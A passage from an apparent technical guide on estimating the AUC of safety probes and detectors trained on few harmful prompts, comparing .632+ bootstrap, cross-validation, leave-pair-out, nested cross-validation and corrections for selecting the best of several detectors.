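| 20 items, 2 features | 0.418 | 0.424 | 0.380 |
| 20 items, 800 features | 0.211 | 0.354 | 0.312 |
| 40 items, 800 features | 0.079 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| 100 items, 800 features | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.053 |

(The difference between the classes was weaker in the 800-feature simulation with 20 items than in those with 40 and 100.)

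With few features, the out-of-bag error rate was about right, and the .632+ correction made it too optimistic. With 800 features (genes) and 20 items (patients), the out-of-bag error rate was far too high, and the correction removed less than a third of the excess. Selecting 10 features out of 800 is much harder with the roughly 13 distinct items in a bootstrap sample than with all 20, so the refitted classifiers were much worse than the final one. With 40 items, the correction was almost exactly right. With 100 items, the classifier had nearly stopped improving and the out-of-bag error rate of 0.078 was accurate, but the correction still lowered it to 0.053.

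The apparent error rate was zero in every row, so it couldn't have warned anyone which case applied.

*Prediction error estimation* (Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer, 2005) compared resampling methods for genetics classifiers that select their features from thousands of candidates. The .632+ estimate had one of the lowest mean squared errors but, consistent with the other genetics evidence, was "quite biased" in small samples when the classes differed strongly. A team that builds a probe from a few dozen flagrant examples also has few positives and hopes for a strong signal.

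Jiang and Simon also used real data on 240 lymphoma patients with 7,399 genes each. They repeatedly trained a simple linear classifier on 20 patients and tested it on the other 220. The true error rate averaged 0.211, the out-of-bag error rate 0.327 and the .632+ estimate 0.279.

We don't know how well these results carry over to probes. Jiang and Simon report that their comparisons gave the same results with other ratios of items to genes, and when they selected 30 genes instead of 10. But they measured error rates on balanced classes, using classifiers that rely on a few selected features. A penalised probe uses all its activations, and losing a third of the distinct positives may hurt it less. None of these studies measured the bias of the .632+ AUC for a classifier with thousands of weights and a few dozen positives.

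### Measuring the learning curve

Instead of assuming a learning curve, a team can measure part of it. The adjusted bootstrap of Jiang and Simon does this for error rates:

1. Leave out one item.
2. Draw bootstrap samples of several sizes from the remaining items, from 0.75 times the size of the data to 10 times. The smallest contain about 53% of the distinct items and the largest nearly all of them.
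3. Refit the classifier on each sample, including any feature selection, and test it on the item left out.
4. Do this for every item and average the errors at each sample size.
5. Fit the curve $e(m)=a\,m^{-\alpha}+b$ to the averages, where $m$ is the expected number of distinct items, and read off its value at the full number of items.

Drawing more items than the data contain brings in more of the distinct ones. Leaving the test item out beforehand guarantees that there is still an item to test on.

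The table gives each method's average error rate, with its RMSE in brackets, for the linear classifier with 20 items and 800 genes.

| Estimate | Real difference between classes | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.184 | 0.500 |
| Out-of-bag | 0.359 (0.19) | 0.538 (0.07) |
| .632 | 0.229 (0.08) | 0.344 (0.16) |
| .632+ | 0.318 (0.16) | 0.516 (0.05) |
| Adjusted bootstrap | 0.237 (0.13) | 0.534 (0.13) |

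The .632 estimate looks best when the data contain real signal, but only because the fixed weight it gives to a meaningless apparent error rate offsets an out-of-bag error rate that is far too high. When there is no signal, as with the random labels in the previous section, the estimate is far too optimistic. A team can't know in advance which case applies to its data, so .632 is not a safe replacement for .632+.

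The adjusted bootstrap had a moderate bias in both columns and was not noticeably too optimistic in any simulation. This is the main reason Jiang and Simon recommend it for small samples. However, it is not clearly more accurate, because fitting a curve to noisy averages adds scatter. On the lymphoma data with 20 patients, its average was 0.247, so its bias was about half that of .632+, but both had an RMSE of about 0.12.

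Efron and Tibshirani had already found this trade-off in 1997. They took a second round of bootstrap samples from the first, which reduced the share of distinct items from 63.2% to about 50.2%, and drew a straight line through the two error rates to predict the value at 100%. The estimate is 3.83 times the first error rate minus 2.83 times the second, which amplifies any noise that the two do not share. For nearest neighbours with 14 items, this correction raised the RMSE of the out-of-bag error rate from 0.122 to 0.149, almost the same as for leave-one-out cross-validation. They concluded that attempts to remove the remaining bias add too much variance.

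For that reason a learning curve is more useful as a check on the .632+ estimate than as a replacement for it. Jiang and Simon did not test their method on AUC, but the idea is easy to adapt. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, a team could proceed like this:

1. Hold out one positive and 50 randomly chosen negatives.
2. From the rest, draw subsets without replacement that contain 8, 12, 16 and 19 positives, with negatives in the same proportion.
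3. Repeat the entire building procedure on each subset, and record the share of the 50 held-out negatives that score below the held-out positive, with ties counting half.
4. Do this for each of the 20 positives, with 50 draws at each size, and average the shares at each size.

This takes 4,000 refits, which is feasible for a probe on stored activations. All four training sizes share the same held-out items, so a difference between them reflects the amount of training data rather than the difficulty of the test.

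If the average AUC is 0.88 with both 12 and 19 positives, the probe has stopped improving as positives are added. The out-of-bag AUC will then also be about 0.88. The .632+ formula raises this to about 0.92, so its estimate is about 0.04 too high.

Suppose instead that the AUC rises from 0.84 with 8 positives to 0.88 with 16, so that doubling the positives cuts its distance from 1 by a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12. At the same rate, the AUC would be 0.89 with all 20. Refits with about 13 distinct positives would have an out-of-bag AUC of about 0.87, and the .632+ estimate would be 0.91. The estimate would therefore add about 0.04 to the out-of-bag AUC, when training on all 20 positives justifies only about 0.02. A steeper learning curve could justify the whole increase or a larger one.

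The extrapolation from 16 or 19 positives to 20 is small. Extrapolating further is riskier, but it is an established technique in medical imaging. *Predicting Classifier Performance with Limited Training Data* (Basavanhally, Viswanath and Madabhushi, 2015) uses error rates from repeated small subsamples to predict performance on larger datasets for breast and prostate cancer, and checks the predictions by cross-validation on a larger dataset. A safety team could use the same approach to decide whether labelling another 50 harmful prompts is worthwhile.

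The curve can correct the estimate for the amount of training data, but every point on it depends on the same 20 harmful prompts. If these are easier to detect than most, the whole curve is too high. When the curve is flat, the out-of-bag AUC is the better number to report. When it is still rising, the out-of-bag AUC is a conservative estimate, and the team can report the .632+ estimate beside it, with a note on whether the curve supports the higher value.

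## Cross-validation as an alternative

A bootstrap sample contains only about 13 of a team's 20 distinct positives, so the .632+ formula has to approximate the effect of the missing ones. Cross-validation can train on 16 to 19 of the 20, which leaves less to correct for. But cross-validation has problems with AUC that it does not have with error rates, and one common way of combining the results can give a useless detector an AUC of 0.

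### Averaging and pooling

Stratified k-fold cross-validation works as follows:

1. Divide the positives into k equal groups and the negatives into k equal groups. Each fold is one group of positives plus one group of negatives.
2. Set one fold aside and run the entire building procedure on the rest.
3. Score the items in the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every fold.

With 20 positives, 1,000 negatives and five folds, each detector trains on 16 positives and 800 negatives and scores the other 4 and 200.

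The averaged AUC is the mean of the AUCs computed within each fold. The pooled AUC is a single AUC computed from all 1,020 scores together. Yousef proves that averaging and pooling give the same result for error rates. They give different AUCs because pooling also compares scores from different detectors.

Averaging the AUC over folds and pooling the scores from all folds are both in current use. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports the average over five folds for probes that detect harmful responses. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which tests how typos affect safety probes, reports both the averaged and the pooled AUC. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), for a medical-imaging package, describes pooling the scores from ten folds to imitate leave-one-out cross-validation and defends this as a way to minimise bias, although leave-one-out is the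 most biased choice for AUC.

### Why pooling misleads

Suppose there are two folds, each with one positive and one negative:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fold 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each detector ranks its own pair correctly, so the averaged AUC is 1. The pooled AUC is 0.75 because the first detector gives higher scores overall, which puts the negative in fold 1 (0.7) above the positive in fold 2 (0.6). This difference between detectors would do no harm in use, where a single detector scores every prompt.

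Random differences in scale like this one pull the pooled AUC towards 0.5, but a systematic difference can push it much lower. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every item its own fold, so pooling is the only way to get an AUC from it. Suppose a useless detector ignores the text and always outputs the share of positives in its training data. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, that share is 4/19, or 0.21, when the item left out is a positive, and 5/19, or 0.26, when it is a negative. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, the two shares are 0.0186 and 0.0196, but the AUC is still 0 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

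The closer a real classifier's scores stay to the training share, the more it behaves like this. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the same class sizes with one meaningless feature. The leave-one-out AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression, whose penalty pulls scores towards the training share. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports an average AUC of 0.23 for penalised logistic regression on random data, and 0 at the strongest penalties. A team that uses leave-one-out AUC to choose its penalty will therefore tend to choose one that is too weak.

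The problem also occurs with ten-fold cross-validation, where Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, saw pooled AUCs below 0.3 on random data. Stratifying the folds removes the systematic part of the bias if the class sizes divide evenly by the number of folds. With 23 positives and ten folds, some detectors train on 20 positives and others on 21, so some of the bias returns. Parker and colleagues fix this by deleting at most one item per class from each training set, so that all training sets have the same class counts. Austin and colleagues do the equivalent for leave-one-out by also removing a random item of the opposite class. On 49 public datasets, each cut to 50 items, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81.

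These repairs do not put the scores of different detectors on one scale. Austin and colleagues found that trying to fix this by standardising each detector's scores afterwards can produce AUCs above 0.5 on random data.

This bias may be smaller for probes than these examples suggest. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) reports that the leave-one-out bias of ridge regression on random data disappeared when the number of features rose from 10 to 1,000, probably because a thousand features affect the scores far more than the small change in the training share does. A very heavily penalised probe could still be affected. Averaging within folds needs no extra refits, so there is little reason to risk the bias.

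### When folds have too few positives

The averaged AUC needs at least one positive in every fold. If a team splits 20 positives and 1,000 negatives into ten folds without stratifying, more than three quarters of the possible splits leave at least one fold with no positives, so its AUC can't be computed. Stratifying prevents this as long as there are no more folds than positives, but it can't help when each fold is a whole dataset. *Latent Undertow* holds out 29 datasets in turn, but its AUCs come from only the 7 that contain both classes.

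If a fold has a single positive, its AUC is just the share of the fold's negatives that this one prompt outscores. Averaging the folds equally can also give positives unequal weight. With seven positives in five folds, three folds have one positive and two have two. A positive alone in its fold then counts for a fifth of the average, and each of the others for a tenth. Weighting each fold by its number of positive-negative pairs corrects this. The misalignment-persona paper avoids very small folds by requiring at least five items of each class per fold, so five folds need at least 25 positives.

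Even when every fold contains positives, most positive-negative pairs go unused. Ten folds with 2 positives and 100 negatives each give only 2,000 of the 20,000 possible pairs. The random split determines which 2,000 are used. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that the resulting noise grows with the number of folds.

Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, measured this noise by analysing one small dataset 50 times. The dataset had about 15 positives and 67 negatives. Single runs of tenfold cross-validation gave AUCs from 0.805 to 0.964, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Averaging 20 runs with different splits reduced the standard deviation to 0.008.

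A team with 1,000 negatives should see less of this. In O'Connell and Speiser's formula, the variance from missed pairs is proportional to $(k-1)/(mn)$ for $m$ positives and $n$ negatives. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, that part of the standard deviation is between four and five times smaller than in Smith and colleagues' dataset. But the splits also change which positives each detector trains on, and extra negatives do not remove that noise.

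Paired k-fold cross-validation compares every positive with every negative. It splits each class into k groups, then holds out each combination of one positive group and one negative group in turn. Yousef gives the formal definition and warns against the version with only k fits, which has a higher variance. With five groups per class, the method takes 25 fits and compares each of the 20,000 pairs once. Five repeats of ordinary fivefold cross-validation also take 25 fits, but on average they cover only 67% of the pairs.

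### Leave-pair-out

Leave-pair-out cross-validation takes this to its limit:

1. Set aside one positive and one negative.
2. Run the entire building procedure on everything else.
3. Score both items with the new detector. Record 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat for every possible pair and average the results.

Each comparison uses scores from a single detector, so differences in scale between detectors don't matter. Every training set has the same class counts, so the share of positives doesn't shift. Each detector trains on 19 of the 20 positives. The method doesn't split the data randomly, so it gives the same answer every time if the building procedure is deterministic.

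The drawback is that the classifier must be fitted once for every pair of one positive and one negative. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, that is 20,000 fits, which would take about 33 minutes at a tenth of a second each, or more than two years at an hour each.

The simplest shortcut is to hold out one positive and a tenth of the negatives at a time, which takes 20 × 10 = 200 fits. This is paired cross-validation with 20 groups of positives and 10 of negatives. It still compares every pair once and trains each detector on 19 positives. The only loss is that each detector trains on 900 negatives instead of 999, which should rarely matter.

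For some classifiers, algebra can replace the refits. *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) describes an efficient calculation for regularised least squares, a form of ridge regression that fits the 0/1 labels directly. The fitted scores are $\hat y=Hy$, where $y$ holds the labels and $H$ is a matrix that depends only on the features and the penalty. For a pair $S$, the scores from a detector trained without that pair are

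$$\tilde f_S=y_S-(I-H_{SS})^{-1}(y_S-\hat y_S)$$

where $H_{SS}$ is the two-by-two block of $H$ for the two items. One fit and 20,000 very small matrix inversions give the exact leave-pair-out AUC. This works only if the team fixed the penalty in advance, and it does not carry over exactly to logistic regression.

Leave-pair-out produces only a list of wins and losses, which isn't enough to draw an ROC curve. The tournament variant of Montoya Perez and colleagues also holds out pairs from the same class. Each item's tournament score is the number of other items it scores higher than when the two are held out together, and ranking the items by tournament score gives a full ROC curve. With 1,020 items this requires 519,690 fits, so it is practical only for small datasets or with the algebraic shortcut.

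The ranking can be inconsistent because a different detector scores each match. Item A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. Such cycles were rare for ridge regression and somewhat more common for nearest neighbours, where the tournament AUC was slightly too low on synthetic data. Montoya Perez and colleagues advise also computing the ordinary leave-pair-out AUC and checking that it agrees with the tournament AUC before using the curve.

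### Harrell's correction

Harrell's optimism correction is the other bootstrap method in common use. It refits the detector on each bootstrap sample, measures how much higher the refitted detector's AUC is on that sample than on the original data, and subtracts the average difference from the apparent AUC. *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* describes it as a standard approach, available in the R package rms, and the University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Bootstrap Model Validation* suggests about 200 resamples.

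If the apparent AUC is 0.92, and the refitted detectors average 0.94 on their own bootstrap samples and 0.90 on the original data, the estimated optimism is 0.04 and the corrected AUC is 0.88.

The overlap between each bootstrap sample and the original data matters most for probes. If a probe separates its training data perfectly, the apparent AUC and the AUCs on the bootstrap samples are all 1, so the corrected AUC is the average AUC of the refitted probes on the original data. The probe trained on both items in about 40% of the pairs in that average, on one item in another 47%, and on neither in only 13%.

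An extreme memoriser scores the positives it trained on highest, the negatives it trained on lowest, and everything else at random in between. It ranks every pair correctly except half of those in which both prompts are new. Harrell's correction gives this useless detector an AUC of about 0.93, whereas leave-pair-out and the out-of-bag AUC both give 0.5 on average. A penalised probe is less extreme, but Harrell's correction still overestimates its AUC.

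### Studies that compare the methods

In *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011) simulated small datasets and found that many standard approaches estimated AUC with a large bias or variance. They recommended leave-pair-out cross-validation, which they found was almost unbiased and had an error that varied as little as that of the best alternatives.

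Montoya Perez and colleagues later ran similar simulations with 30 items, 3 to 15 of them positive, and 10,000 datasets per setting. With ridge regression on random data, leave-pair-out had almost no bias with either 10 or 1,000 features. When the data contained real signal, its AUC estimates were somewhat too low, partly because each training set leaves out two items. The estimates from all the methods varied most with only three positives.

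The simulations with 1,000 features had between 0.003 and 0.015 positives per feature. That range includes the previous section's probe, at 0.006, whereas none of the .632+ studies of AUC came close to that ratio. This is the best reason to prefer leave-pair-out for probes, but the evidence is limited because the simulated features were independent of each other, unlike a model's activations, and Montoya Perez and colleagues did not test the bootstrap.

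Smith and colleagues split two large datasets of real medical records into many small ones, fitted a logistic regression to each, and measured its true AUC on all the others combined.

| | Down syndrome screening | Emergency caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Small datasets | 50 | 150 |
| Positives in each | 15 or 16 | 25 or 26 |
| Negatives in each | 66 or 67 | 102 or 103 |
| Predictors | 3 | 5 |
| Mean apparent AUC | 0.915 | 0.741 |
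| Mean true AUC | 0.886 | 0.681 |

Leave-one-out cross-validation underestimated the AUC on both datasets. Training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest underestimated it on the caesarean data and had large errors on both datasets. A single run of tenfold cross-validation was unbiased but noisy. Leave-pair-out, Harrell's correction and 20 repeats of tenfold cross-validation were all unbiased, with similar errors. The median error was 0.015 to 0.018 larger for the two-thirds split than for leave-pair-out, and 0.007 larger for the single tenfold run.

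The good methods differed only in harder simulations. With five or fewer events per variable, Harrell's correction tended to overestimate the AUC, especially when the true AUC was 0.71 or less. Cross-validation tended to underestimate it, by a smaller amount. Yet Harrell's correction often had the lower mean squared error in these cases because its estimates varied less. When the true AUC was 0.9 or higher, the three methods performed about equally well.

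Geroldinger and colleagues added the .632+ estimate to the comparison. They simulated 12 scenarios with 50 or 100 items, a quarter or half of them positives, and five predictors. They fitted three kinds of logistic regression to 1,000 datasets per scenario and measured the true AUCs on 100,000 new items. Leave-one-out did worst. In the worst scenario, it underestimated the AUC by 0.274 for ridge regression and by about a quarter of that for the other two kinds.

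Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-pair-out cross-validation, fivefold cross-validation with 40 repeats, Harrell's correction and .632+ performed too similarly to recommend one over the others. The two bootstrap methods had the smallest root mean squared error in all but two scenarios. Part of the advantage of .632+ comes from its cut-off at the no-information value, as in Efron and Tibshirani's experiments. The average true AUC never exceeded 0.684, so these simulations provide little evidence about how the methods perform on good detectors.

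O'Connell and Speiser show that, in large samples, leave-pair-out has the lowest variance of the k-fold methods for AUC, provided that more training data doesn't make the estimate more variable. They dispute the view, held by many statisticians, that leave-one-out methods vary a lot because their training sets are nearly identical. The result is reassuring for leave-pair-out, but they checked their formulas with 250 to 1,000 items and only two features, so it isn't evidence about how the method behaves with 20 positives and thousands of weights.

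### Choosing a method

| Positives | Refit takes a second or less | Refit takes hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No resampling estimate is possible | No resampling estimate is possible |
| 2 to 9 | Hold out one positive and a block of negatives at a time, and list the result for each positive | Use a detector that needs no training on these positives, such as a prompted judge, and test it on them |
| 10 to 100 | Hold out one positive and a block of negatives at a time, and average | Paired fivefold (25 fits), or one stratified fivefold run with averaged AUC if 25 fits cost too much |
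| More than 100 | Stratified fivefold with at least 20 repeats | Keep a separate test set and treat the detector as fixed |

The studies directly support three parts of this advice: avoiding leave-one-out and other pooled AUCs, stratifying the folds, and repeating k-fold cross-validation when refitting takes little compute. They also show that the choice between leave-pair-out, repeated k-fold and Harrell's correction makes little difference for models with a few predictors and at least ten events per variable.

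The boundaries between the rows are a matter of judgement, and so is the preference for cross-validation over .632+ for probes. The main argument for cross-validation is that it keeps more distinct positives in each training set. In the spam experiments of Tyagi and Heimersheim, with one to ten positives, doubling the positives raised the AUC by roughly 0.026. At that rate, training a probe on a bootstrap sample from ten positives would lower its AUC by nearly 0.02, while leaving out one positive would lower it by about 0.004. The .632+ formula is meant to correct for the larger loss but doesn't measure it.

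With two to nine positives, no average is very reliable. A team with four positives trains each detector on three, and each positive determines a quarter of the AUC. Tyagi and Heimersheim could judge their probes because they had separate test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, which a developer with four real cases does not have. It is more informative to report that three of the four positives outscored 99% of negatives and the fourth outscored 40% than to report the average of 0.84.

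Geroldinger and colleagues suggest checking a result with a second resampling method when the sample is small. For a probe, the .632+ estimate takes little compute, so it can serve as a check on leave-pair-out. If the two estimates differ, the learning curve from the previous section can help show which is closer to the true AUC. The team should choose its main estimate in advance, because reporting whichever is higher would bring back some of the optimism that both methods are meant to remove.

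## Detectors tuned or selected on the test data

Any choice a team makes by looking at detectors' scores on the test items is part of building the detector, even if it involves no training. If a program can make the choice, repeating it inside every resample removes the optimism it causes. If a person made it, resampling can't remove the optimism, so the team needs harmful prompts that weren't used to make the choice.

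### Choices that involve the test items

| Choice | How teams usually make it | Can a program repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe layer | Try every layer and keep the one with the highest AUC | Yes |
| Penalty on large weights | Keep the value with the best cross-validated result | Yes |
| Training mix | Try several blends of public, synthetic and in-house data | Yes, if training is quick |
| Judge prompt | Read the errors and rewrite the instruction | Only if a program does the rewriting |
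| Threshold | Adjust it until few harmless prompts are blocked | Yes (it has no effect on AUC) |
| Detector to report | Compare several and report the best | Yes, from the stored scores |

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that checks whether someone has removed a language model's safety training. The scanner runs 16 harmful prompts and 16 matched harmless ones through the model and measures how far apart the two groups of activations are, in standard deviations. It does this at the layers in the middle of the model and reports the largest separation, using the same prompts to choose the layer and to measure the separation there.

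For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reported separation was 8.37, above its 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to a related choice, fitting the direction of measurement to the same pairs, and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval. The lower end is more cautious but doesn't correct for the number of layers tried.

The scanner's thresholds were set on the same 14 models on which it was tested. With those thresholds, the scanner put 11 of the 14 models in the category that matched the model's label. When Messenger recomputed the thresholds for each model from the other 13, the number fell to 10.

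### Repeating every choice in every resample

Every step that depends on the data must run again on each resample, using only the items in that resample. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed how much this matters. One of their datasets had 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours, with measurements of 2,000 genes. A search for the genes with the lowest leave-one-out error found three that gave an error rate of 6.5%. When they repeated the search inside each resample, tenfold cross-validation and the .632+ bootstrap both estimated the error rate at about 15%, even with about eight genes. On a leukaemia dataset, the same change raised the estimated error rate from 0% to about 5%.

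Splitting the data after the search does not solve the problem. An earlier analysis of the colon data used all the samples to choose three genes, then randomly split the samples into training and test sets 200 times. Its average test error was 10.7%, still well below 15%, because the test samples had been used to choose the genes.

For a probe, the same mistake is to pick the layer once, using all the items, and then cross-validate only the weights. Suppose a team has 20 positives, 1,000 negatives and stored activations from 32 layers, and wants to try five penalties at each layer. A correct procedure is:

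1. List the 160 settings before looking at any results.
2. Hold out one positive and a tenth of the negatives.
3. Divide the other 19 positives and 900 negatives into five folds, and cross-validate a probe at each of the 160 settings.
4. Take the setting with the highest average AUC and fit a probe with it to all 919 items.
5. Record the share of the held-out negatives that score below the held-out positive, counting ties as half.
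6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every combination of one positive and one tenth of the negatives, and average the 200 shares.
7. To build the detector itself, run steps 3 and 4 on all 1,020 items.

This takes about 161,000 fits, or four and a half hours if each fit takes a tenth of a second. For the .632+ estimate, a bootstrap sample replaces the training items in step 2, and the items left out of that sample replace the held-out items. The repeated prompts in a bootstrap sample cause a problem, which is discussed below.

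Different rounds will often choose different layers, which is fine because the result estimates the average AUC of the whole procedure, including the search. If the 200 rounds choose a dozen different layers, those layers probably perform too similarly to distinguish with this data, and the team would lose little by fixing one in advance. If the team chose a layer or penalty using other data, it doesn't need to repeat that choice in each round.

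### The best of ten equally good detectors

Suppose a team tests ten fixed detectors and reports the best AUC. None of the detectors was trained on the test items, so each AUC is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the ten is biased. *RiGoR*, a set of reporting guidelines for risk models, calls this model-selection bias and warns that it remains even after a team corrects the apparent AUC for optimism.

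Let all ten detectors have a true AUC of 0.85, and let the test set contain 50 positives and 1,000 negatives. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives each AUC a standard error of 0.034. If the ten estimates are independent and roughly normal, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat A_i\right]\approx 0.85+1.54\times 0.034=0.902$$

The team would typically report an AUC of 0.90 for a detector whose true AUC is 0.85. The usual 95% interval around the winner would also lie entirely above the true value in about 22% of such comparisons, when it should do so in 2.5%. (*Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance* develops lower limits that allow for the selection.)

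Detectors tested on the same items have correlated estimates, and luck that raises all ten AUCs together doesn't help any one of them to win. If every pair of estimates has correlation $r$, the bias shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$:

| Detectors compared | Independent | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
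| 100 | 0.085 | 0.047 | 0.027 |

Choosing the best of ten unrelated detectors therefore gives a more optimistic AUC estimate than choosing the best of a hundred very similar ones. Probes at neighbouring layers are likely to be highly correlated, while a probe and a prompted judge may make quite different errors.

The normal approximation fails close to an AUC of 1. With 20 positives and a true AUC of 0.95, the standard error is also 0.034, but adding 0.052 gives an impossible 1.002. As calculated earlier, a detector that misses one harmful prompt in twenty has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 positives. If ten such detectors miss prompts independently of each other, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 99%.

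The bias is not limited to equally good detectors. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, give a short proof from Jensen's inequality, which for AUC states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat A_i\right]\;\ge\;\max_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_i\right]$$

On average, the highest estimated AUC is at least as large as the true AUC of the best detector. The gap depends on the number of detectors, how correlated their estimates are, the sample size, and how much better the best detector is than the rest. If one detector is much better than the others, it gets the highest estimate in almost every sample, and the gap nearly disappears.

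Choosing the detector with the highest AUC is still sensible, but the AUC that the team then reports for it is biased. Readers can judge how large the bias might be only if they know how many detectors the team tried, and *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* recommends that researchers disclose this number.

### Nested cross-validation

The seven-step procedure for the probe is a form of nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop tests the result on items the inner loop never used. The usual reference is Varma and Simon (2006), *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, although *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Stone had already defined the method.

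Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier on data in which the classes did not differ. According to *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, the ordinary cross-validated error of the tuned classifiers was far too optimistic, while the nested cross-validated error was almost unbiased. In that paper's own simulations on random noise, nested cross-validation and a simple split into training and test data both gave chance-level results at every sample size.

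Tsamardinos and colleagues measured the bias of AUC estimates on real data. They drew samples of 20 to 500 items from nine datasets, chose the best of 610 combinations of algorithms and settings for each sample, and measured its true AUC on the held-out 70% of the data. The chosen combination's ordinary cross-validated AUC was too high in samples of up to 100 items. Nested cross-validation had little bias overall, though with 40 items its estimate was still too high by 0.033 on one dataset and 0.031 on another. In separate simulations with 50 to 2,000 candidates, the ordinary cross-validated accuracy of the chosen candidate was up to 0.17 too high.

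The disadvantage is the number of fits. With $K$ folds and $C$ settings, nested cross-validation and the final search together take

$$K^2C+K+1$$

fits. For five folds and the 160 probe settings this is 4,006, or less than seven minutes at a tenth of a second each. It is much cheaper than holding out one positive at a time, but each outer round has only 16 of the 20 positives, and its inner loop trains on 12 and tests on 4. A search with so few positives will often choose worse settings than the final search does with all 20, so the estimate can be too low.

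### Correcting the winner without refitting

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which resamples the scores instead of refitting the detectors:

1. Cross-validate every candidate and store its scores on the held-out items, with one row per item and one column per candidate.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the rows.
3. Find the candidate with the highest AUC on the drawn rows.
4. Compute that candidate's AUC on the rows that were not drawn.
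5. Repeat several hundred times and average the results of step 4.

The method also works when the candidates are fixed detectors and there is a single test set. A team comparing ten guard models or ten saved judge prompts scores each item only once per detector, and the correction then takes seconds. In the example above, it would give 0.85 on average instead of 0.902, because the left-out rows do not affect which detector wins in step 3. For AUC, the draws in step 2 should be stratified.

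In the simulations of accuracy, this correction gave lower estimates than nested cross-validation, by 0.013 on average and by 0.034 in the worst case, which had only 20 items. On the nine real datasets, its estimates were also mostly a little too low. Underestimating a filter's performance is safer than overestimating it when a team is about to deploy the filter.

When the scores come from cross-validation, step 3 pools scores from different folds, which can make the AUC estimate badly wrong, as the previous section showed. Tsamardinos and colleagues warn that the scores must be on the same scale, although pooled and averaged AUCs performed similarly in their preliminary tests. The correction is therefore most useful for fixed detectors, which don't have this problem. For tuned probes, nested cross-validation with the AUC computed within each fold is safer.

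### Copies of the same prompt

Tuning inside a bootstrap sample can favour overfitted settings, because copies of one prompt often land on both sides of an inner split. If a bootstrap sample with 20 positives is split into five inner folds of four, a positive in the test fold has a 56% chance ($1-0.95^{16}$) of having an exact copy among the 16 positives in the training folds.

In *Adapting Prediction Error Estimates for Biased Complexity Selection in High-Dimensional Bootstrap Samples*, Binder and Schumacher (2007) measured the effect for gradient boosting, which builds a model in many small steps, each making it more complex. They simulated data with 100 items and chose the number of steps by fivefold cross-validation. The table shows the results for 1,000 correlated features and a medium signal. The subsamples in the last column contain 63.2% of the items, drawn without replacement. The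 last row concerns the .632+ estimate of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

| | Original data | Bootstrap samples | Subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of steps | 10.5 | 181 | 8 |
| Median number of features used | 7 | 39 | 5 |
| Average bias of the .632+ estimate | – | 12% too high | 1% too high |

A higher Brier score means worse predictions, so the bootstrap made the models look worse than they were. The refitted models were far more complex than the model built on the original data, and they did worse on the left-out items. Copies inside the tuning loop can therefore make the final estimate too pessimistic, even though they make the inner results too optimistic.

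Keeping all copies of a prompt in the same inner fold may not be enough to prevent this. Binder and Schumacher found that copying items also strengthens chance associations between features and labels, and that these associations lead to overly complex models even when there are no copies to leak.

*Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) explains why with a simple test of whether a mean is zero. A bootstrap sample carries the chance variation of the original sample and adds more from resampling. This doubles the variance of the test statistic, so a test that should wrongly reject 5% of the time does so 17% of the time. A procedure that keeps features because they look significant will therefore keep too many on a bootstrap sample.

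Subsampling without replacement avoids both problems, because no item appears twice. Binder and Schumacher recommend it in place of bootstrap samples, but they admit the theory for combining it with the .632+ weights is weak. They also found that it worked less well for AUC than for the Brier score. Holding out one positive and a block of negatives at a time creates no copies either, which is another reason to prefer it for a tuned probe.

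Binder and Schumacher found an exception to the rule about repeating every choice. The .632+ estimate was also fairly accurate when they chose the number of steps once, on the original data, and used it in every bootstrap sample. They suggest that a single number carries too little information about the left-out items to do much harm. Choosing a probe's layer from 32 in the same way might be similarly harmless, but nobody has shown this, and Binder and Schumacher still advise repeating the choice.

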